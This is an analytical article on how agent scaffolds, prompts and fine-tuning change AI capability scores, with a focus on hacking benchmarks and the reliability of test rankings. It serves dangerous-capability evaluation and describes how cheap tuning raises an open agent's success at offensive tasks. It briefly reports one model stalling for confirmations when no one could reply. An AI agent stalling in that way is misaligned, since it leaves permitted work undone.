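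Starace treats the scores without the 314 attempts as the corrected ones. But the error tended to occur after the software trimmed earlier web addresses from the agent's history. This happens in long runs, which probably involve harder questions, so excluding the affected attempts could inflate the planning scaffolds' scores. For Opus with planner-actor-rater, the error affected 43 of the 258 Level 2 attempts. The gap with ReAct would be 14 points if all 43 would have failed without the error, and 31 points if all 43 would have succeeded.

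Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes, contrary to the registered plan, because the cost was unpredictable in trial runs. This applied to every model and scaffold, but it may have changed the size of the effect, since a separate planning step is probably more useful to a model that can't reason at length before it acts. People who use these models as agents will often leave reasoning on.

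### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

If the scaffold affected stronger models less, crude tests would become more accurate as models improved. Starace predicted that the three leading models would show smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku. The study tested this with a regression that predicts the chance of a right answer from the model, the scaffold and the level, while allowing some questions to be harder than others. Letting each scaffold's effect vary by model improved the fit far more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001), so the models differ in how much the scaffold affects them.

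The predicted shrinking of scaffold gaps in stronger models did not occur at Level 2. With interrupted attempts left out, the gaps at that level were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models. The Level 1 gaps did shrink as predicted, from 25 points to 13 to 3, but Opus scored at least 80 per cent in every scaffold at that level, which left little room for a better scaffold to help.

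The rejection of the original prediction depends heavily on the comparison with ReAct, which had different tools from the other scaffolds. For the two scaffolds with the same tools, the Level 2 gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, much closer to the original prediction, though Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit. The study is good evidence against assuming that the problem will go away as models improve, but weak evidence that it gets worse.

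### Similar totals on different tasks

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared four scaffolds on 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 real software projects. The agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex CLI are scaffolds for general programming, while EnIGMA and the Cybench agent are for capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. All four ran GPT-4.1, with limits that kept the average cost to about $2 per task.

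The four scaffolds solved similar numbers of tasks. OpenHands solved 141, or 9.4 per cent. But 18.4 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one of them, nearly twice the best scaffold's total. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaffolds have complementary abilities.

Chance could produce the same numbers. Suppose that a fifth of the tasks each have a 47 per cent chance of being solved on any run, whatever the scaffold, and the rest are impossible. One run would then solve 9.4 per cent of the tasks on average, and four runs would together solve 18.4 per cent, even if all four used the same scaffold. Ruling this out would take several runs of each scaffold.

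Some of the difference is probably real, since the agents worked differently. OpenHands tended to chain several commands together, while the CTF scaffolds relied more on writing scripts. The explanation may not matter much to an attacker, because someone who can make four runs per task can solve 18.4 per cent of the tasks whether the extra successes come from differences between the scaffolds or from luck. A tester who reports only one scaffold's total would miss about half of those solved tasks.

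The choice of model had a much larger effect on the totals. In OpenHands, success rates ranged from 2 per cent or less for some specialised programming models to 17.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. These are 2025 models, so the rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Some of the differences between models may also come from how well they suit the scaffold. OpenAI's o4-mini solved only about 2.5 per cent of the tasks, partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation when no one was there to reply. It might have scored higher with a scaffold that prompted it to continue.

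The results also suggest that disabling reasoning in the GAIA study may have lowered some models' scores more than others'. On a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its success rate from 7.7 to 22.0 per cent in the same scaffold. Reasoning helped the three other models in that comparison only modestly.

### Small changes to prompts and tools

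Testers adjust a scaffold more often than they replace it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when government evaluation bodies varied one agent's settings. They tested two unnamed open models, Model E and Model F, on Cybench's 40 tasks and on 79 generally easier tasks from the InterCode benchmark. The models had ten attempts at each task.

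The testers tried two new prompts, one with extra instructions on reasoning and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave an example. Neither helped. On InterCode, the first lowered Model E's average success rate from 67.5 to 62.0 per cent, and the second lowered Model F's from 56.5 to 50.8 per cent. On Cybench, the reported averages stayed between 7.7 and 10.5 per cent, so a bad prompt could not have lowered them much. Model E scored higher than Model F throughout.

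In a statistical model that combined all the variations, changing the prompt had no significant effect. That is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which model is better. But the exercise doesn't rule out an effect of about six points on InterCode, which could move a model across a threshold.

Removing the tool for running Python or the one for running Bash commands had no significant effect on success either. This was a mild test, because both programs stayed installed on the machine and an agent could use either tool to run the other program. But the workarounds used more tokens. On InterCode, removing the Python tool multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F. With a tighter token limit, the same change might have lowered their scores much more.

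Some other settings affected only one of the two models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, significantly lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's, possibly because Model F had other settings that limited the randomness. A tester who uses the same temperature for every model to be fair may therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

Model E also ran out of tokens on 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely improved its success rate. It was often stuck, and in 55 per cent of its runs it wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row. In one example, it tried to give up, failed, and then wrote again that it was giving up. Model F could use the give-up tool, and often did so long before it reached the limit.

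The virtual machine may also have contributed to the failures. An automated reading of the InterCode logs found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 harder tasks but in very few of the easy ones. Missing software showed a similar pattern. The scores alone can't show whether the harder tasks were difficult because the agents lacked things they needed, or whether the agents looked for outside help only after their other ideas had failed.

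### Improving an agent on purpose

A real attacker would try to make the agent better at hacking, which the changes in the joint exercise did not seriously attempt. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent could improve with a small computing budget. They started with an openly available programming model in a published CTF scaffold and removed the scaffold's give-up tool. They then explored five general ways to improve the agent, some using more computing during the attack and others changing the model or scaffold beforehand. They allowed no help from human experts or stronger models.

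The original agent solved 58 per cent of 36 InterCode tasks on a single attempt. Eight hours of computing on an H100, a processor used to run AI models, raised the success rate to more than 81 per cent and cost less than $36.

Part of this gain comes from a change in the measure. The 58 per cent is for one attempt, while the best results count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. That is fair when an attacker can practise on a copy of the target, but not when a failed login locks the account. Wei and colleagues measured the two situations separately and found larger gains where the attacker could start again. The tasks are also fairly easy, since they come from a competition for high-school students, and there are only 36 of them, so each one changes the score by 2.8 percentage points.

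The result matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer loses control of both the model and its scaffold. The score at release describes only one of the agents that people might build. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers, at a minimum, increase the number of attempts and the length of each run until the score stops rising, but this would not cover deliberate changes to the model or the scaffold.

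### Models trained for one scaffold

A model can also learn patterns specific to one scaffold. Developers often fine-tune models (train them further) on records of agents completing tasks. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) report that most public collections of such records for programming agents come from one scaffold, OpenHands. They tested four fine-tuned models, and the models they were built from, in OpenHands and three other scaffolds. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. The table shows the percentage fixed on the first attempt.

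| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego (from Qwen3-32B) | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA (from Qwen3-32B) | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 (from Qwen3-32B) | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (original) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius (from Qwen3-30B) | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

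In OpenHands, the four fine-tuned models score within five points of each other. In Claude Code, SERA drops from first to last and Nex-N1 rises from third to first. SWE-Lego comes last in OpenCode and first in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code. Someone who chose a model by its OpenHands score could easily choose the wrong one for a different scaffold.

SWE-Lego scored 8.4 per cent in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls. Most runs therefore contained no action that the scaffold could carry out. The score is accurate for that agent system, but it is a poor measure of how well the model can program. A small program that translates the tool calls into a format OpenCode can read might recover much of the loss.

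The fine-tuned model still beat its original in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold, the exception being SWE-Lego in OpenCode. Some improvement therefore usually carried over to other scaffolds, but scores in a familiar scaffold overstated how much. Some of the drop may reflect differences in procedure, because Thangarajah and colleagues ran the tests in the other three scaffolds themselves but took the OpenHands scores of the fine-tuned models and the original Qwen3-30B from earlier reports.

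They argue that fine-tuning causes the unevenness, because the original models' scores vary less between scaffolds. The variation is smaller in percentage points, but it is less clear that it is smaller in proportion. Qwen3-32B's worst score is about a quarter of its best, while SERA's is about half.

A second experiment is better controlled because the same team tested the model before and after training. They fine-tuned another open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on records of 576 successful runs in Claude Code. Its success rate rose from 42.8 to 52.8 per cent in Claude Code, from 35.4 to 39.2 per cent in mini-swe-agent, and from 46.0 to 47.6 per cent in OpenCode. The OpenCode gain amounts to only eight tasks and may be due to chance. A tester who used only OpenCode would therefore have missed the ten-point improvement in Claude Code. The training also changed the scaffold in which the model scored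 highest, from OpenCode to Claude Code.

Thangarajah and colleagues think that a model mainly learns how to plan from a scaffold: how to divide up the work, when to stop exploring and what to do after a failure. To support this, they gave the untrained Qwen3-Coder-30B plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its success rate in Claude Code rose from 42.8 to 57.8 per cent. The plans clearly helped, but part of the gain may have come from the planner already having worked out the problem, since it was a stronger model and had up to 500 extra turns to explore the code.

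This means no scaffold is neutral for a risk assessment. Running every model in the same simple scaffold may favour models trained on a similar one. If a model could do much more in the scaffold its developer trained it for, the common test will understate the danger, and attackers may be able to use that scaffold too.

Agent rankings may not always be so unstable. Starace cites work by Ndzomga covering 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which rankings remained stable when the scaffold changed, although scores became harder to predict. As with quiz scores, rankings are probably more reliable when the systems differ widely in ability.

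### How far published tests lag behind

Finding a good scaffold for a model takes skilled work, and testers don't always put the same effort into every model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and put less effort into the rest. METR treats its results as reasonable lower bounds on what the models could do. But the bounds may be closer to actual capability for some models than for others, which could distort comparisons.

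Academic papers have a broader version of this problem. Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026), which Starace summarises, audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. It found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time of the evaluation on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. These index points can't be added to or compared with Opus's 28-point gap, which is measured in percentage points of tasks solved.

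The GAIA experiment shows how much one model's score depends on its scaffold, while the audit shows how far the research literature as a whole trails the best available conditions. Both problems can affect the same paper, so a paper's claim that "AI agents" can't do some task may describe a weak set-up that was already behind the best available when the researchers tested it.

Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little extra work and helps show whether a reported score depends heavily on the scaffold. If the two scores differ widely, the tester knows not to rely on either one alone. Two low scores are not enough to show that a model is below a danger threshold, because a third scaffold might still do much better.

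## How reliably agent evaluations rank models

Testing models with a second scaffold shows whether their ranking changes, but not how many scaffolds or tasks a tester needs to get a stable ranking. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972, offers a way to estimate those numbers when scores depend on several testing conditions at once.

### What counts as signal

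The tester first decides what to rank, which the theory calls the object of measurement, and names the conditions over which the ranking should hold, such as new tasks or other scaffolds. She then separates signal from error in the scores. Signal is the variation between objects that persists across those conditions, and error is the variation that could reorder the objects. Reliability is signal divided by the sum of signal and error, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* distinguishes the study that estimates these parts from the later one that uses the estimates to plan a better test.

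In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy and colleagues apply the theory to AI agents and find that reliability depends heavily on whether the tester wants to rank models or agent systems. For example, in *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash beat a MiniMax model on a subset of SWE-bench when both ran in Codex CLI, but MiniMax won when both ran in OpenCode. A company choosing an agent to deploy can use this result to buy the combination of model and scaffold that works best. For someone who wants to know which model is more capable, the fit between model and scaffold is a source of error, because the two scaffolds give opposite answers.

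*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" differently, to mean that an agent behaves consistently when someone repeats a task or changes it slightly. An agent could be perfectly consistent in this sense and still rank first in one scaffold and last in another.

### The coefficient for ranking models

Suppose every model attempts the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues' coefficient for ranking the models, with V standing for variance, is

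V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

- V(model) is how much the models differ in overall ability, averaged over tasks and scaffolds like those in the test.
- V(model × task) is how much models have strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, beyond what their overall ability and the tasks' difficulty would predict.
- V(model × scaffold) is how much some models gain more than others from a particular scaffold.
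- V(rest) is everything else, including luck in a single run and any effect peculiar to one model on one task in one scaffold.

The variances are on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. On that scale, the standard formula for pass-or-fail results gives V(rest) a fixed value of π²/3, or about 3.29. The average difficulty of the tasks and the average quality of the scaffolds don't appear, because they raise or lower every model equally and so don't change the ranking.

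Suppose, for illustration, that V(model) is 1, V(model × task) is 1 and V(model × scaffold) is 0.5. The table shows how much error remains from each source under four designs.

| Design | Error from tasks | Error from scaffolds | Remaining error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scaffold, 50 tasks | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 1 scaffold, unlimited tasks | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 scaffolds, 17 tasks | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
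| 5 scaffolds, 10 tasks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

With one scaffold and 50 tasks, the reliability coefficient is 1 / 1.586, or 0.63. Its square root, 0.79, is the correlation between the models' scores in this test and their average scores over all such tasks and scaffolds. Adding more tasks can raise the reliability to at most 0.67, because every task uses the same scaffold, which gives some models an advantage over others. Using three scaffolds with 17 tasks each raises it to 0.78, with 51 runs per model instead of 50.

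A test that uses only one scaffold doesn't reveal the error from scaffolds. The tester sees a variance of 1.5 between models, which is the sum of V(model) and V(model × scaffold), and can't separate the two. If she attributes all of it to the models, she will calculate a reliability of 1.5 / 1.586, or 0.95. That figure is correct for ranking these models within this scaffold, but the reliability for ranking the models themselves is 0.63.

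### Nine leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs (29,923) come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton University maintain. These runs cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. The other 13 benchmarks come from Harbor-Index, a small collection of hard tasks, and they used these only to check one of the later results.

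The table gives the reliability of each of the nine leaderboards. The published variance estimates match the model figures only if those figures describe a test with a single scaffold. The last column, calculated from the column before it, therefore gives the reliability each leaderboard would have with three scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Ranking agent systems | Ranking models | Models, unlimited tasks | Models, unlimited tasks and three scaffolds |
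|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.96 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.94 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.87 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.86 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.79 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.64 |
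| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.59 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.44 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.35 |

All nine leaderboards rank agent systems reliably, but only two have a reliability of at least 0.65 when ranking models. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and by only 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks.

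Hardy and colleagues also estimate inter-scaffold reliability, which compares two scaffolds drawn at random and measures how far they would put the same models, on the same tasks, in the same order. It is

[V(model) + V(model × task)/t] / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold) + V(rest)/t]

Model-by-task variation counts as signal here because both scaffolds are run on the same tasks. In the illustration with 50 tasks, the result is 1.02 / 1.586, or 0.64. Estimates for the real leaderboards range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95 per cent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so its two scaffolds may agree moderately well or hardly at all.

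Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total much, as the four CyberGym scaffolds seemed to do. Hardy and colleagues pooled the data from all nine leaderboards and estimated an 84 per cent probability that the tasks an agent solves depend more on its scaffold than on its model. They found no evidence either way on whether average performance varies more between scaffolds or between models.

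Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable, because a scaffold that helps every model equally can push some past a threshold without changing their order. The coefficient for scores therefore also counts the average effects of tasks and scaffolds as error. In the illustration with one scaffold and 50 tasks, if tasks vary in difficulty by 5, scaffolds vary in quality by 0.5, and tasks vary by 1 in how well they suit each scaffold, a model's score has a reliability of 0.45, compared with 0.63 for its rank. On several of the real leaderboards, the reliability of scores is close to zero, and Hardy and colleagues conclude that none of the nine leaderboards can support reliable claims about a model's score.

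### Few models ran in more than one scaffold

Estimating how well models fit scaffolds requires running the same models in several scaffolds, and the leaderboards contain little such data. Each benchmark used two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. USACO has 14 combinations of model and scaffold for 13 models, so only one model can have run in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of 24 models did. The estimates for those benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions, and the figure of 0.375 for USACO could easily be far off. The estimate for Online-Mind2Web is more reliable because ten of its 13 models ran in both scaffolds.

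The scaffolds are not a random sample either. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with a specialised one, often developed alongside the benchmark. A specialised scaffold may reorder models more than another general-purpose one. The three-scaffold figures in the table rest on the assumption that new scaffolds would resemble the old ones, so they are rough guides.

Hardy and colleagues tested how much their results depend on individual models and benchmarks. Removing any one model hardly changed the estimates, and the models' share of the total variation stayed between 2.8 and 3.6 per cent. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, one of the nine benchmarks, had a much larger effect, and most of that benchmark's influence came from the scaffold its designers built for it.

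The reliability figures also depend on the statistical method. A more conventional way of fitting the same formula estimated the differences between models at exactly zero on USACO and AssistantBench, which would make the reliability zero too. SciCode's reliability of 0.811 depends on the log-odds scale, which magnifies small differences between very low scores. Every model solved fewer than 10 per cent of SciCode's tasks. The variance estimates that Hardy and colleagues publish for ordinary percentages imply a reliability of a little over 0.4.

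Even so, ranking agent systems is much easier than ranking models, and adding tasks does little to narrow the gap. This broad pattern is much more certain than the reliability of any single leaderboard.

A full grid, with every model tested in every scaffold, would give better estimates. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends such grids, along with counting how many pairs of models swap ranks between scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) uses a grid of ten models and seven scaffolds, with 274 tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) adds repeated runs, which help distinguish a poor fit between model and scaffold from chance variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment on SWE-bench Verified in which scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten runs of the same model in the same scaffold. A grid also needs enough models. With only five models in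 four scaffolds, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) could only place the reliability of a combined safety score between 0 and 0.88.

### Evidence that models matter more

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, in the Terminus-2 scaffold and in the model developer's own scaffold. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. They also found that a single general ability explained most of the variation in scores.

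The two results are compatible. The eight models ranged from GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6, so V(model) was bound to be large. If V(model) were 4 instead of 1 in the earlier illustration, one scaffold and 50 tasks would give a reliability of 0.87. This helps anyone who wants to tell a weak model from a strong one, but developers mostly need to compare strong models with each other, as Meta did.

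Comparing gaps also ignores how well each model fits each scaffold. Two scaffolds could rank the models in opposite orders but have the same average score, and the gap between them would be zero. Shi and colleagues didn't test any developer's scaffold with another developer's models, so their results can't be used to tell whether GPT-5.4 would do better than Claude in Claude Code.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings remain stable when the scaffold changes, but it ranks agent systems, not models. In one test, Ndzomga chose a subset of tasks using results from some scaffolds, then checked whether the subset ranked agents from another scaffold in the same order as the full benchmark. The best selection method ordered about 90 per cent of pairs correctly. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were worse, accounting for 65 per cent of the variation when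 the scaffold was new and 90 per cent when it could be a familiar one. This agrees with Hardy and colleagues that a leaderboard ranks agent systems reliably, but it doesn't show that a model that beats another in one scaffold will also beat it in a different one.

### How to spend a test budget

A tester who can afford N runs per model can use the coefficient to divide them. With t × s fixed at N, the remaining error stays the same, so only the errors from tasks and scaffolds matter. Their sum is smallest when the number of scaffolds is

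s = √(N × V(model × scaffold) / V(model × task))

In the illustration, N is 50 and the formula gives five scaffolds with ten tasks each. But going from three scaffolds to five raises the reliability only from 0.78 to 0.79, and each extra scaffold takes engineering time that the formula leaves out, so two or three would probably be sensible. The case for more is stronger where models and scaffolds interact strongly. Even with unlimited tasks, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take at least nine scaffolds on GAIA and 23 on Online-Mind2Web.

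Spreading the runs over several benchmarks also helps when ranking models on agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the same number of tasks gives a reliability of about 0.44 when drawn from one benchmark and 0.75 when drawn from nine. The Harbor-Index data showed a similar pattern. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

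By that point, most of the remaining error again comes from scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues' pooled estimates imply that nine benchmarks with unlimited tasks in one scaffold would reach about 0.76, and that adding a second scaffold throughout would raise this to about 0.84.

But a general ranking may not suit a security tester. Pooling results across benchmarks treats a model's unusual strength on one benchmark as error, but that strength is what someone assessing the risk of intrusion needs to find. A model that is unusually good at hacking would look ordinary if a tester averaged its hacking results with its results on airline bookings and chemistry problems. For cyber risk, the tester should pool different kinds of hacking test, such as capture-the-flag tasks, real vulnerabilities and cyber ranges.

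Ndzomga's money-saving method has a similar drawback. It keeps only tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44 to 70 per cent. Those tasks separate agents best because the others are mostly too easy or too hard. But in a test for dangerous capabilities, the first success on a task that every earlier agent had failed may be the most important result. This filter would have excluded The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, before Claude Mythos Preview completed it.

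### What a single-prompt test can't estimate

A security quiz has no scaffold, so its results contain no information about how well models fit scaffolds. Its calculated reliability can still be very high. With the illustrative values above and WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions, the error from questions and luck would be only (1 + 3.29) / 1,987, or about 0.002, and the reliability would be 0.998. Another 1,987 questions of the same kind, asked in the same way, would therefore rank the models almost identically, but this reliability doesn't measure whether the order would hold once the models had tools.

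Treating the quiz as one more scaffold gives a generous estimate of the effect. The number of scaffolds is then one, and the illustration's limit of 0.67 applies however many questions the quiz has. The true figure is probably lower, because two scaffolds both let the model act and see the results, so they have more in common with each other than either has with a quiz.

Adding questions to a single-prompt test or repeating it does not reduce the main uncertainty, which is whether the test ranks models the same way agent evaluations do. To reduce that uncertainty, a tester has to run at least some of the same models as agents, in more than one scaffold, and compare the rankings. If the rankings differ widely between scaffolds, no single-prompt test could match all of them closely, so the agreement between scaffolds also indicates how well any such test could do.

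The coefficient describes average performance over scaffolds, but someone misusing a model can choose the scaffold that works best. Suppose one model solves 50 per cent of hacking tasks in each of three scaffolds, and another solves 20 per cent in two of them and 80 per cent in the third. The first model has the higher average (50 against 40), but an attacker who can try all three scaffolds would choose the second. A study could therefore rank the averages with near-perfect reliability and still misjudge which model is more dangerous. Testing more scaffolds also makes the tester more likely to find the one an attacker would use.

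### How much of this applies to hacking

None of the 22 benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied is dedicated to security. Harbor-Index includes two tasks from CyberGym, the benchmark of vulnerabilities in real software, but the analysis required at least three. The reliability of model rankings on hacking tasks is therefore unknown. It could be high, as on CORE-Bench Hard, or low, as on the web-browsing benchmark.

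One result suggests that hacking tests may need more tasks than most. Shi and colleagues found that three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark could usually recover its full ranking of agent systems, with an average correlation of 0.92. For CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, the correlation was 0.75, which they attribute to the variety of its tasks.

*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small student project by Ho at Stanford, applied generalizability theory to hacking agents. Ho gave four models 30 minutes each to find weaknesses in a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. The score combined whether the service kept running during the test with whether the agent avoided harms such as exposing personal data or changing the plant's settings unsafely. The reliability was 0.871.

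That figure is high for a study of eight runs, but every run used Codex as its scaffold. If Codex suited one model better than the others, that advantage would look like a difference between the models, as in the illustration where 0.63 appeared to be 0.95. Another 22 per cent of the variation came from a mix of luck and models doing relatively better in one scenario than in the other. These can't be separated because no run was repeated. Ho treats the results as a pilot and not as a ranking.

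The study also shows how reliable scores can still be misleading. Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3 235B tied for the best safety score. Across the two scenarios, Gemini found one of the 21 known weaknesses and Qwen found two. They did little harm but also accomplished very little. Claude Haiku found 15 weaknesses and got the lowest safety score. It left the water plant's service working in only 17 per cent of checks. A high safety score might therefore reflect care or incompetence, and more runs would not show which. The tester would need to compare agents that made similar progress.

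A test can even give perfectly repeatable scores that don't depend on the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined their own benchmark, in which agents download and clean trade records. Claude and another leading model, Kimi, both averaged 97.5 points, and a simple script with no language model got 96.8. The scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself, which left the model with almost no decisions to make. The grader checked only the answer's format, so it gave an invented set of records the same mark as the correct one. When the team left those decisions to the models and compared the records with the right answers, scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

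The reliability coefficient would have revealed part of this problem, because models that all score the same have no variance to count as signal. It would not have revealed the faulty grader if the models had differed in how neatly they formatted their answers, because the ranking could then have been stable across tasks and scaffolds while measuring only neatness. Hardy and colleagues likewise say of their own results that a benchmark can be reliable without being valid.

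They offer some evidence that their estimates of overall ability apply beyond the nine leaderboards. They compared the estimates with results on four other agent benchmarks, after removing overlapping tests. The estimates agreed better with the outside rankings than simple average scores did (mean rank correlation 0.79 against 0.46). But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically clear. The outside benchmarks covered software repair, command-line work, calling software functions and customer service, so the comparison gives no direct evidence of how well a ranking predicts success in hacking, let alone against a defended network.

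## Forecasting agent performance from general benchmark scores

Testing agents is expensive. By Ndzomga's figures, running one agent on seven common benchmarks costs about $800 in fees, and running a leading model on GAIA alone can cost over $2,800. If ordinary question-and-answer tests could predict agents' results, a tester could skip most of those runs.

The argument that single-prompt scores can predict agent risk starts from a general ability that seems to make scores on different tests rise and fall together. If this ability exists, cheap tests can measure it, and a curve fitted to past models can convert the measurement into an agent's expected success rate.

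Models' scores on different tests are correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, cites two earlier studies in which the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.56 across 29 models and 0.73 across 591 models. In Kearns's own data, on 4,395 models, the average rank correlation is 0.64.

### From test scores to agent success

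Psychologists use latent factor models to explain correlations like these. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, f is its score on one or more hidden factors, and L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test reflects each factor. The error term, e, covers everything specific to a single test, such as confusing instructions. With one factor, standardised scores and unrelated errors, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 would correlate at 0.72.

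Suppose three quizzes each have a loading of 0.8, and a new model scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations above the average model on them. Its mean score is 0.8, and dividing that by the loading gives a simple estimate of its factor score, 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. Averaging three quizzes instead of using one lets some of the errors cancel out.

The next step is from the factor to success as an agent. A straight line would eventually predict success rates below zero or above 100 per cent, so forecasters use an S-shaped curve:

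P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βf))

The tester estimates α and β from models scored on both the quizzes and the agent test. β sets how steeply success rises with the factor, and α sets how easy the agent test is. A better scaffold might raise α. The table uses β = 2, with α = −4 for a basic scaffold and −2 for a better one.

| Factor score | Success, basic scaffold | Success, better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
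| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 88% | 98% |

Raising the factor score from 0 to 1 adds 10 percentage points in the basic scaffold, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 38. A steady improvement in quiz scores can therefore come before a sudden improvement in agents, which a tester who knows the curve can predict. Small errors in the factor score change the forecast most where the curve is steep. If the true score is 2 and the estimate is 1.5, the forecast is 27 per cent instead of 50.

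The models are in the same order in both columns because both curves always rise. But a tester who fitted the curve in the basic scaffold would forecast 12 per cent for a model that succeeds half the time in the better one. (The table also assumes that the better scaffold helps every model equally on the log-odds scale, which the GAIA experiment gives good reason to doubt.)

### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

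In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to forecast the performance of real agents from general benchmark scores. They began with 77 openly available models from 21 families and their scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation, to reduce each model's scores to three numbers. The first, roughly a general average, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and all three together about 97 per cent.

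Within a family, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. For a model in family f trained with C operations, the capabilities are approximately

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

where θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently that family turns computation into capability. This lets a forecaster combine families that developers trained in very different ways, instead of needing a separate trend for each. An S-curve then converts the three capabilities into a success rate.

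Ruan and colleagues forecast the performance of chat models on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They fitted the curve to the weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the top tenth. The predictions were accurate, even though the top models scored more than 10 points above those used for fitting. Programming ability had a large weight in both forecasts, which makes sense for agents that act by writing commands.

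However, the top tenth consisted of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, which makes only three predictions about two models from 2023. The results are promising, but a method could get three predictions right by luck, and three are too few to estimate its typical error well.

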